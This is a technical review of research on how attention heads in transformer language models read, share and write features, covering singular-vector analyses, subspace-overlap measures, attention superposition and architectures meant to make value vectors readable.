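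Two observations suggest that this sparsity doesn't arise simply because a few singular values are much larger than the rest. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, and the sparsity disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values.

The count of terms probably makes the scores look simpler than they are, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum equals or exceeds the total, and terms can be negative. If the contributions are 6, 5, −4 and −3, the total is 4. The first term alone exceeds it, so the count is 1 even though all four terms matter. Franco and colleagues also used a measure based on the absolute size of every term, which avoids this problem, and found the same trend in Pythia.

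This is good evidence that singular vectors are a special basis for these heads' attention scores. It is weaker evidence that each vector is a feature, because the researchers did not examine features in the language models directly. Franco and colleagues note that some singular vectors may instead match directions that many features share.

### What would have to hold for values?

The value side is simpler, since neither the softmax nor the rotation that encodes word order applies to it. One can also write down a matching target. Suppose the OV circuit should turn each wanted feature φ_i into an output direction ψ_i with gain g_i, and turn every other feature into nothing. The least-squares solution is

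W_O W_V = g_1 ψ_1 (Σ⁻¹φ_1)ᵀ + g_2 ψ_2 (Σ⁻¹φ_2)ᵀ + …

where Σ is the same kind of matrix as XXᵀ. Each term reads one whitened feature, as in the theorem. But the terms are the singular value decomposition only under further conditions:

- The whitened read directions must be perpendicular. Country and language probably fail this condition, given how hard they were to separate on RAVEL.
- The output directions must also be perpendicular. "France" and "Paris" are likely to overlap in what they predict.
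- The terms must differ in strength. If two are equally strong, any rotation of the pair is an equally valid decomposition.
- The head must not carry more features than it has dimensions. Some GPT-2 heads hold hundreds of mappings from subjects to attributes, although many of these may share directions.

Training must also discourage the head from passing on anything else, and this pressure may be weaker for values than for attention. An irrelevant feature that raises a token's attention score takes weight away from the right token. The same feature in a value vector may be harmless if no later layer reads the direction the head writes it in. A direct test would be to add value and output matrices to the toy model and check whether their singular vectors also match features.

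### Several functions in one head

Researchers used singular vectors to study the value side before anyone had a theory of alignment. According to *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that heads in different layers communicate along a few singular directions of their value matrices. *Beyond Components* extends the approach to what happens inside a single head.

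Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the MLP matrices, into singular directions. They trained a mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each direction, to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. In the OV and MLP matrices, a mask of 0 replaces a direction's signal with the signal from a slightly altered prompt that has a different correct answer, so the mask has to keep the directions that distinguish the two prompts.

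This was tested on three tasks: naming the recipient of a gift, predicting a number larger than another number in the text, and choosing "he" or "she". A KL divergence of 0 would mean the masked model's predictions match the original model's exactly.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
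| Larger number | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

This reduction works well for the pronoun task but not for the larger-number task, where the exact-match score is 0.33. The learned selection did much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or choosing directions at random. However, this comparison covers only selections of singular vectors. Showing that singular vectors are a better basis than others would also require training masks on rotated directions, as in the control that Franco and colleagues used for attention scores.

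The most detailed example is head 6 in layer 9, which helps copy names in the recipient task. Three of its singular directions respond to different things:

- The first responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a sequence than to later ones.
- The seventh separates names from actions, with an average activation of +3.5 on names and −4.4 on words such as "went" and "gave".
- The 28th responds to names wherever they occur, and often more strongly at their first mention. In one prompt it fell from 5.2 to 2.1 between the first and second mentions of "Kevin".

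One head can therefore respond to several separable properties. Activations show what a direction responds to, but not how the head uses that direction. A direction that detects names could help determine where the head attends, or it could be part of what the head copies.

The pronoun task provides causal evidence about a head's output. Ahmad and colleagues found fixed directions that favour "he" or "she", and changing a single number along them reversed the model's choice every time. This shows that the write directions control the answer, but not that the matching read directions isolate gender from a name's other attributes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful functions, and that the masks do not fully establish each direction's causal role.

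### How much do two read subspaces overlap?

Comparing whole subspaces doesn't require choosing directions within them. If two heads in a layer read the same subspace, they can read the same attributes from a token. If their read subspaces are perpendicular, they receive separate parts of the hidden state.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure the overlap with principal angles. The first principal angle, θ_1, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first two, and so on. The projection kernel adds up their squared cosines:

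PK = cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + … + cos²θ_r

It ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to r for identical ones. If both subspaces are spanned by axes from the same perpendicular set, it equals the number of axes they share. It depends only on the subspaces, so changing the basis of a head's value space doesn't affect it.

Two random subspaces have an expected score of r²/d. In GPT-2 small, where r = 64 and d = 768, this is about 5.3 out of 64, and the formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive gives a standard deviation of only 0.11. For Pythia 6.9B, the expected score is 4 out of 128.

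Among the heads of GPT-2 small, the scores for pairs of value projections differed clearly from the random distribution, as did the scores for pairs of query, key or output matrices. Heads with the same known function, such as copying a name, also tended to have more similar subspaces when similarity was averaged over the four kinds of matrix.

A clear difference from random can still be small in practice. Because random scores vary so little, an average shift of half a dimension out of 64 would be more than four standard deviations. Yamagiwa and colleagues report a KL divergence, which does not show whether the overlap is higher or lower than chance. They caution against using their formula as a strict significance test, because even the pairing closest to random had a noticeably different spread.

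The same measure can show which earlier heads write into the subspace that a later head's value projection reads. It was less successful at identifying heads with known functions from these connections than from connections into queries and keys. It did highlight head 7 in layer 4, whose value projection reads directions that many earlier heads write to. This head attends mostly to its own position, so it may relay information that earlier heads have gathered there.

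All three models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters. When heads share a value projection, only comparisons between groups of heads are informative.

### Pieces of weights that span several heads

Both approaches so far take the head as the unit of analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues divide up the weights without assuming that a function belongs to one head. Adversarial parameter decomposition, their method, expresses each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, like a term of an SVD. Unlike SVD terms, the pieces do not have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions, so they could match features that overlap.

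The method determines the pieces by their effect on the model's output. During training, a second network estimates how important each piece is for each token. An adversary then weakens the supposedly unimportant pieces in whatever combination changes the output most. Training penalises that change, and also penalises marking many pieces as important. The method therefore favours pieces that the model either needs on a given token or can do without in almost any combination.

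Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, a hidden dimension of 768, and six heads of dimension 128 in each layer. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and on average 205 of them were important for a given token. The second layer's value projections accounted for 226 of the roughly 10,000 pieces. One of these 226 was active on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on words for positions in time, such as "December".

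Each piece of the value projection reads the hidden state before the layer divides the projection's output among the heads, so one read direction can supply several heads. Most pieces did have weight in several heads. If a head receives most of the 226 pieces, it holds more pieces than its 128 value dimensions.

The pieces describe the model imperfectly. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its training. The read directions also depended on the random seed. The average similarity between a direction and its closest match in a second run was 0.52, compared with 0.13 before training.

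### One behaviour, several read subspaces

Bushnaq and colleagues traced previous-token attention in the second layer of this model to one query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token and spread over several heads. Researchers often attribute this common behaviour to a single head. One head in the layer fits that description best, but others also attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

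Heads that attend to the same token may copy the same information from it or different information. To find out which, the researchers compared the read subspaces of the five heads that seemed to take part. Unlike the projection kernel, their measure gives more weight to directions that a head passes on strongly and along which the hidden states vary most. Two random heads of this size would have a similarity of about 0.14 if the measure were not adjusted for variation in the hidden states. The researchers used simulation to estimate the random baseline for the adjusted measure.

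The similarity between read subspaces was close to this baseline or slightly below it, while the similarity between write subspaces was close to it or slightly above. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these effects as "very weak" and interpret them as a tentative sign that the heads read different parts of the previous token's hidden state, which would let the layer copy more than the 128 numbers that fit through one head. The result was similar for heads that attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks.

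The phrase "non-overlapping subspaces" in the paper's heading for this result is too strong. Six heads of dimension 128 could divide the 768 dimensions with no overlap, since 6 × 128 = 768. But at the random level of overlap, one head's read subspace contains on average a sixth of the squared length of any direction that another head reads, so the heads do not divide the hidden state into separate subspaces.

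Heads with low average similarity can still all read a few of the same directions. For the punctuation behaviour, the researchers list the five value pieces that each head reads most strongly, and two pieces appear on all six lists. One is active on punctuation and symbols, and the other distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Some overlap is expected because the ranking favours pieces with large weights. Still, a feature that is prominent in one head's values may also be prominent in the others', even if the heads read mostly different directions.

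### What the heads write together

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) reported in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* that only about 60 per cent of the directions account for 99 per cent of the variance in attention outputs, the combined output of a layer's heads. The 2026 version, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, gives a similar figure for effective rank, which is a different measure.

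The effective rank describes how evenly the variation is spread over directions. One divides each singular value by their total to get shares p_k, and then computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Effective rank and explained variance can differ considerably for the same data. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If the values are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.7, or 68 per cent of the four dimensions, although two directions hold 99 per cent of the variance.

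Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of around 60 per cent for attention outputs, compared with around 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 39.1 per cent of the attention output's directions, about 1,600 of 4,096, avoided more than 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by replacing the output with zeros. For MLP outputs, the same recovery required 95.3 per cent of the directions. Measuring recovery relative to zeroed outputs makes the remaining damage look small, as it does for sparse autoencoders.

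Part of the shortfall is expected, because even a random square output matrix stretches some directions more than others. If the heads' averages varied equally in every direction, such a matrix would reduce the effective rank to about 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues trace much of the low dimension to the trained output matrix, which further compresses the heads' averages, and suggest that the heads' output subspaces overlap. That overlap would be consistent with the slightly raised overlap between write subspaces in the 67-million-parameter model.

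Autoencoders trained on attention outputs have many dead latents, apparently because their random initial directions mostly point outside the low-dimensional subspace that the heads use. For an autoencoder with a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B, starting the directions inside that subspace and changing the optimiser reduced the share of dead latents from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent.

These figures don't measure how much the heads read. Two heads could read perpendicular subspaces, one encoding countries and the other encoding spelling, and write what they read into the same few dimensions. The attributes would be separate in the heads' values but overlap again in the residual stream, so measuring the layer's output would underestimate how well the value projections had separated them.

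## Does one head carry one feature, or do heads share them?

Two earlier findings suggest that features may not map one-to-one onto heads. One head in GPT-2 small had separate directions for names and for the first token of a sequence, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced previous-token attention to weights that several heads share. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that each attention behaviour is spread over several heads, while each head takes part in several behaviours. A behaviour here means moving certain information between certain tokens, such as copying the country from a city's name to a later word.

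If the hypothesis is right, one head's values hold only part of the signal for which country Paris is in, mixed with parts of the signals for unrelated behaviours.

### A toy task that needed fewer heads than expected

The idea began with one-layer transformers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describe models trained on random tokens in which a few patterns occurred more often than chance. Each pattern was a skip-trigram, a rule that predicts the next token from the current token and one earlier token. Two such rules are:

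- If 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4.
- If 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5.

A single head that attends back to 0 cannot follow both rules, because it copies the same thing from 0 whichever token is attending. The same limitation produced the error "keep … at mind" in the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied. Rules that conflict in this way are called OV-incoherent. When the data contained more of these rules than the model had heads, the trained model spread each rule over at least two heads, which looked like superposition.

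Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected this interpretation. Two heads are enough for a large number of these rules, with zero loss:

1. A predicting head attends from the current token to itself and raises the score of the token that the rule would predict. It raises 4 at every 1 and 5 at every 2, whether or not 0 has occurred.
2. A cancelling head attends to 0 if there is one and otherwise to the current token. It copies nothing from 0. From the current token, it writes the negative of the predicting head's output.

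Suppose the predicting head adds 10 to the score of 4. The total is 10 + 0 = 10 if 0 has occurred and 10 − 10 = 0 if it hasn't, so the heads together implement a conditional rule. In trained models the roles were less clearly separated, and each head handled some of the rules. But the task needs fewer heads than the number of rules had suggested, and the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name for what they had found.

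The example still shows that studying heads one at a time can mislead. On its own, the predicting head seems to follow the rule "4 comes after 1", which is false in most of the data. Removing the cancelling head would make the model predict 4 where it shouldn't, rather than weaken the behaviour.

### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

An OV-coherent task keeps the current token fixed and makes the answer depend on two earlier tokens. What a head should copy from one token then depends on another, which the head may not be attending to.

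In one such task, two tokens from 1 to 4 occur somewhere before a final 0, and each unordered pair has its own answer. A trained model with two heads reached perfect accuracy. Each head attended to whichever of the two tokens ranked higher in a fixed order. One head's order, from highest to lowest, was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was the reverse, so together the heads always attended to both tokens.

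Suppose the input contains 3 and 4. The head that prefers 2 attends to 3, which implies there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The head that prefers 1 attends to 4, which implies there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

Neither head's output contains the answer by itself, so this is a better example of shared work than the skip-trigrams. It still doesn't show that the model was short of heads, because one head with at least four value dimensions can solve the task, and the heads in this model had five. Training can spread a behaviour over several heads even when one would be enough.

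### Five behaviours in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic reported a toy model that more closely resembles superposition of features. The researchers made up five behaviours, each with its own sparse random OV matrix and, for every input, its own sparse random attention pattern. A model with only two heads had to reproduce the combined output of all five, after a ReLU.

The model learned two mixing weights for each behaviour, m_i = (m_i1, m_i2), which set how much of behaviour i goes into each head. The same weights mixed the attention patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying out the two heads gives their combined output before the ReLU:

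Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) × (what behaviour j copies, moved by the attention pattern of behaviour i)

The terms with i = j are the five behaviours. The others are interference, in which a head attends according to one behaviour but copies the information for another. The dot products m_i · m_j play the same role as the overlaps between feature directions in the earlier toy model, and the learned weights formed a very similar geometry. For example, if five unit vectors m_i were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring pairs would have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81.

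Superposition tended to disappear when the OV matrices were dense, much as feature superposition does when features are usually active. However, the researchers supplied the five behaviours and the rule for mixing them, so the model shows that heads could benefit from sharing but doesn't show that heads in a language model do.

### Features that can use several heads

To test a real language model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multitoken transcoders on an 18-layer transformer in 2025. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. The multitoken version had 100,000 features, each of which works in three steps:

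1. An encoder computes the feature's strength z_j from the hidden state at each position j.
2. The feature has one weight ℓ for each head in the layer, called its head loadings. These weights combine the heads' attention patterns into one pattern, which carries the strengths to later positions.
3. A decoder multiplies the result by a fixed direction d and adds it to the output.

At position i, with A¹ and A² standing for the attention weights of heads 1 and 2, the feature writes

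d × Σ_j (ℓ_1 A¹_ij + ℓ_2 A²_ij + …) z_j

A feature therefore moves a single number from each token, but any mixture of heads can move it. Many features had easily described attention patterns. For example, one attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Features for copying repeated text relied mainly on the model's known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings.

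The main comparison transcoder, which tied each feature to one head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence for attention superposition and describe all their results as preliminary.

Redundancy between heads would have a similar effect. If two induction heads copy the same name, each contributing half of the signal, an unrestricted transcoder can represent this with one feature. The restricted one needs two, even though each head is interpretable on its own. The unrestricted transcoder can also subtract one head's attention pattern from another's. Some of its features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do because attention weights are never negative.

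Another experiment tested whether a dictionary trained without regard to attention can describe heads well enough. The researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder, then let single heads move its features. Except when very few features were active, this did no better than a single-head transcoder that learned its own features, and it often did much worse. The autoencoder's features also became harder to interpret once heads moved them. Where a head attends therefore seems linked to what it copies, and a general dictionary of the hidden state may lack the directions that best describe a given head's values.

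### The same features in two layers' values

Jermyn and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders directly on value vectors. They joined the value vectors of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained one autoencoder on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on both layers together. These two layers had the clearest induction heads.

At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active latents as the two separate ones combined. The exact ratio depends on how one combines the separate autoencoders' errors. The researchers added the two and divided by √2. They consider the result significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

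The joint autoencoder could also have fewer active latents because the same feature is present at several layers. If the hidden state of "Paris" contains the country at both layer 4 and layer 10, the country can appear in the values at both layers. Separate autoencoders then need one latent each, while a joint autoencoder needs one in total. This would halve the number of active latents even if the heads in the two layers never worked together. The result is therefore better evidence that many heads can read the same feature than that they share one behaviour.

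### How many dimensions does a behaviour copy?

A skip-trigram always moves the same piece of information, so it needs to copy only one dimension, while copying arbitrary text requires many. One might therefore expect two distinct kinds of behaviour, with narrow OV circuits for skip-trigrams and wide ones for copying text.

To check this, Jermyn and colleagues grouped the transcoder's features by their head loadings. Features with the same loadings have the same attention pattern, so they can differ only in what they move. A group of 50 such features might be one behaviour that copies 50 dimensions. Group sizes followed a smooth power law, with many small groups, fewer large ones and no gap between them. This held when they changed the number of groups by several orders of magnitude, and when they used the two-layer value autoencoder instead.

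Group size measures dimension only indirectly, since a dictionary can also split one feature into several. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that heads come in two types, one that picks out a single attribute and another that copies everything.

### Thousands of heads with one value each

A multitoken transcoder has to use the original heads' attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to replace a whole attention layer with a much wider one that learned its own patterns, but had trouble training it. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a similar replacement, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), for every layer of two models.

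In a Lorsa head, the value projection has a single row w_v, so each token's value is one number. The head averages these numbers with its attention weights and multiplies the result by a single output direction w_o:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · h_j)

output at i = z_i w_o

At each position, only the K heads with the largest z contribute to the output. Training minimises the difference between their combined output and the original attention layer's output.

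| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

The last row shows a compromise. Giving queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads made the results much worse, so He and colleagues kept them at full size and shared them across groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads. Each group is almost an ordinary head, except that only a few of its value coordinates are active at a time. This sparsity gives the group's value space preferred directions, which an ordinary head's value space lacks.

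Many Lorsa heads each perform one narrow task. In Pythia 160M, He and colleagues found separate heads for copying "you", surnames and abbreviations. When a language model predicted activity from written descriptions, Lorsa scored higher than attention autoencoders of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons, scored lower in 3 and tied in 15.

An example from Llama 3.1 8B shows that a one-dimensional head need not carry a complete attribute. For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads together passed on the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Each head's value is easy to interpret but fits several numbers, and only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads identified 62 in the same way.

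### How many original heads does each unit need?

He and colleagues also expressed the outputs of Pythia 160M's original heads in terms of the outputs of the Lorsa heads. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for more than 90 per cent of each Lorsa head.

About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one original head. A quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. The paper's main text puts the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads at about 25 per cent, but this detailed count puts it at about 50 per cent. The threshold is also strict, since a Lorsa head that gets 85 per cent of its output from one original head counts as spread over at least two.

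The Lorsa head for copying "you" is split evenly between heads 0 and 7 of layer 5. Both are induction heads, so this looks more like two heads performing the same function than a behaviour that makes sense only when the two are combined.

Wang and colleagues suspect that heads' output subspaces overlap, and they attribute this to attention superposition. The overlap is similarly ambiguous, because heads with similar functions would also have overlapping subspaces.

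### Heads with several jobs

The other half of the hypothesis is that each head takes part in several behaviours. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated how common this is in GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each layer, they joined the outputs of all 12 heads, taken just before the output matrix, into one vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. Each direction in the autoencoder's dictionary therefore has 12 pieces, one per head, and the length of a piece indicates how strongly that head contributes.

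For each of the model's 144 heads, the researchers inspected the ten features to which it contributed the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they do at least two unrelated things.

A test without the autoencoder confirmed one case. The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. On test sets for both tasks, removing this head raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

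*HeadVis*, an interactive tool for examining heads, gives a more detailed picture of a few heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, re-examined a head in an early layer that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. It turned out to do three things:

- In years that the tokenizer splits, such as "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.
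- In long words such as "interpret" and "ability", it attends from a later part to an earlier one.
- From a line break, it attends to an earlier line break.

These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw. The head's queries, keys and outputs also fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the head seems to treat them differently. But the attention patterns did not fully describe what the head does. When the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

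This is good evidence for polysemanticity, but not for a value projection that separates attributes of the same token. The head attends to a different token in each of the three behaviours (a "1", a piece of a word and a line break), so attention has already done much of the separating before the head copies anything.

### Polysemantic without superposition

In an MLP, polysemantic neurons suggest superposition because each neuron writes along only one direction. If a neuron responds equally to French text and to DNA sequences, it writes the same vector in both cases, and later layers can distinguish the two only by using other neurons' outputs.

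Luger and colleagues point out that a head doesn't have this limitation. A head with 128 value dimensions can write to 128 independent directions. It could write information about years along one direction and about line breaks along a perpendicular one, and a later layer could distinguish them using this head's output alone. Such a head is polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head works this way.

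Kissane and colleagues' 90 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of polysemanticity, not of how common attention superposition is. It may be too high, because features that look unrelated to a person may play the same role in a head's computation.

The best example of sharing is another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which helps select the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, it also helps classify sentiment and follow dialogue between two speakers. The features active in each case are different and nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key projection maps them close together. All of them seem to mark content as relevant to what comes next, and the head copies whatever is stored there. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

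Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general function that needs many dimensions, though they have checked only a handful of examples. A researcher who listed its top features could easily have concluded that it does several unrelated things.

A third head shows how much a projection can change the relations between features. It was studied on sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is foreign. In 98 per cent of 185 cases, the head attended from the country's token more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. A country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream, but the average was −0.47 between the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities. The average between the query and the keys for cities in other countries was about zero.

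Both results concern queries and keys, but a value projection is also a linear map and could change similarities in the same way. The similarity between two features in the hidden state is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular head separates them.

### Spread out or in superposition?

By May 2026, the transcoders, value autoencoders and Lorsa had all produced features that draw on several heads. Yet Luger and colleagues, several of whom work with the transcoder researchers, wrote that "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM" of attention superposition.

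The two positions are compatible because they set different standards. The decomposition methods count how many heads contribute to a feature. Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when one looks at several heads together. Heads can share a behaviour in at least three ways, and only the last meets the stricter standard:

| How heads share a behaviour | What one head shows alone | Likely effect of removing one head |
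|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | The whole behaviour, but weaker | The behaviour weakens, or other heads compensate |
| Division of labour | The same attention pattern, but only part of the information | Part of the information is missing |
| Superposition | The behaviour mixed with unrelated ones | Interference appears that the head had been cancelling |

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku found clear signs of redundancy among attention heads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each head contributes to the connection between two features. They multiplied the strength of the connection through the head's OV circuit by the head's attention weight and by how active the two features were.

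In one example, the model had to repeat the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". The researchers weakened the feature for names of aunts and uncles in the keys of the heads that contributed most, about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead. When the researchers also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, apparently because the others could no longer compensate.

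Another prompt was a question about whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another group did when it didn't. Scaling up the output of a single head from either group was enough to reverse the model's answer, and scaling up several strengthened the effect, so each head carried a usable version of the signal.

Heads that look redundant may still have different roles. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues found that head 1 mainly copies when at least two earlier tokens match, while head 5 also copies after a single match. When they changed real text so that only one token matched, head 1's average attention to the token it should copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43. The two heads might copy exactly the same information, but under different conditions.

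Transcoders, Lorsa and autoencoders on attention outputs all describe what a head copies one direction at a time. If a head has one behaviour that copies 50 dimensions, these methods break it into many features, so the number of features is a poor measure of the number of behaviours. *HeadVis* mostly shows one head at a time and favours examples where the head is strongly active, so it could easily miss a behaviour that many heads each contribute to weakly. Luger and colleagues mention this possibility and compare it to a feature for Hebrew text that earlier work found hidden in the weak activity of many neurons. The lack of a confirmed example is therefore only weak evidence against attention superposition.

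### What this means for choosing a head

A researcher might try to isolate the country of "Paris" by picking the head whose values best predict that country. How well this works depends on the kind of head.

If several heads hold redundant copies of the country, it may be easy to read from any of them. But removing it from one head could leave the model's answer unchanged even though the model uses it, since the other copies remain. A fair test of whether the model uses the country would have to intervene on all the heads in the group at once, or freeze the others so that they can't compensate.

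If a head contributes to several behaviours but writes to a separate direction for each, the researcher also needs to find the right direction within its values. The head as a whole would not be selective, but a small subspace of its value space could be. Luger and colleagues propose testing this for the line-width head by building one new head for each behaviour and checking whether the new heads together reproduce the original head's output.

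A head with one general function can be the worst choice for isolating a feature. The answer-selection head and induction heads copy whatever content is stored at the token they attend to, so their values have to carry many attributes. A good description of what a head does therefore doesn't guarantee that it isolates a feature.

With attention superposition, no single head would be enough. Suppose one head's best read-out gives the country plus some of the language, and another's gives the country minus the same amount of language:

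head 1: country + 0.6 × language

head 2: country − 0.6 × language

Neither head's value isolates the country, but the average of the two does. The model can compute this average if both heads attend to "Paris" equally and write their results along the same direction. A researcher can look for such cases by training one probe on the concatenated values of all the heads in a layer and comparing it with the best probe on a single head. If the joint probe is much more accurate on new cities, or leaks much less information about the language, the heads together isolate the country better than any single head does. This wouldn't show that the model benefits, because a probe can combine heads that attend to different tokens when the model runs.

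## Can a model be trained so that its values are readable?

The numbers in an ordinary attention head's value vector have no individual meaning, because the value space has no preferred basis. Finding the country of "Paris" in that vector requires a probe or a dictionary. Some researchers have instead changed the architecture or the training, hoping that single numbers will correspond to recognisable properties.

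### A sigmoid on every value

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, makes a very small change to the head. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, is applied to each value:

v = σ(W_V h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each number in v is a channel, meant to show how strongly a property is present at the token. The queries, keys and output matrix work as before.

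The sigmoid acts on each number separately, so rotating the value space now changes what the head computes. This gives the value vector preferred directions, like those of a layer of MLP neurons. In principle the sigmoid can also filter out interference, which an ordinary value projection cannot. For example, if the read-out x is within 0.11 of 0 when the country is absent and within 0.11 of 1 when it is present, then σ(20(x − 0.5)) is below 0.001 in the first case and above 0.999 in the second.

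A second design, the Boolean head, computes two shorter lists of such numbers, A and B. Its values are the products A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A but not B"). With A = 0.9 and B = 0.8, these are 0.72 and 0.18.

Oskin first tried tying the head's output to the vocabulary so that it would always decode into words. The values collapsed to a constant, because a constant is enough to reproduce each word's overall frequency.

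Two penalties during training make the channels' values easier to read. The sparsity penalty is the sum of all the values, so it favours channels that are usually off. It would not have this effect in an ordinary head, because training could shrink the values and enlarge W_O to compensate. The crispness penalty, v(1 − v), pushes each value towards 0 or 1, because it is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends.

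### How readable are the channels?

Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads for one pass over a collection of web text. A channel counts as legible if its variance across tokens is at least 0.003 and more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The paper calls such channels "selective", but "switch-like" is a safer name because a channel can pass without suppressing other attributes. For example, one that switched on for both French cities and semicolons would pass.

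The table shows the models whose heads all had bounded values, and the best mixed model. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. Lower perplexity is better.

| Values | Penalty | Switch-like channels | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | not defined | 25.4% | 109.4 |
| Sigmoid, all heads | sparsity | 44% | 21.4% | 189.6 |
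| Sigmoid, all heads | crispness | 46% | 22.2% | 209.6 |
| Sigmoid, all heads | both | 59% | 23.1% | 146.2 |
| Boolean, all heads | sparsity | 60% | 24.7% | 129.6 |
| Boolean, all heads | crispness | 56% | 23.7% | 144.4 |
| Boolean, all heads | both | 54% | 23.7% | 142.6 |
| Boolean, half the heads | sparsity | 60% | 27.3% | 94.4 |

Switch-like channels were more common in later layers, where they made up 70 to 95 per cent of channels. Oskin labelled a sample of channels from layer 6 by the tokens that activated them most. One responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", another to "businesses" and "taxes", and a third to the ends of clauses. About half of the channels had a clear meaning.

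That figure needs a control, because random directions can also produce coherent-looking lists of top inputs. The paper does not apply the same naming procedure to the values of an ordinary head.

The variance threshold also excludes some of the best detectors. A channel that is exactly 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 elsewhere has variance p(1 − p), which falls below 0.003 when p is less than about 0.3 per cent. A perfect detector for France would probably be active on a smaller share of tokens than that in general web text, so the test would class it as a constant.

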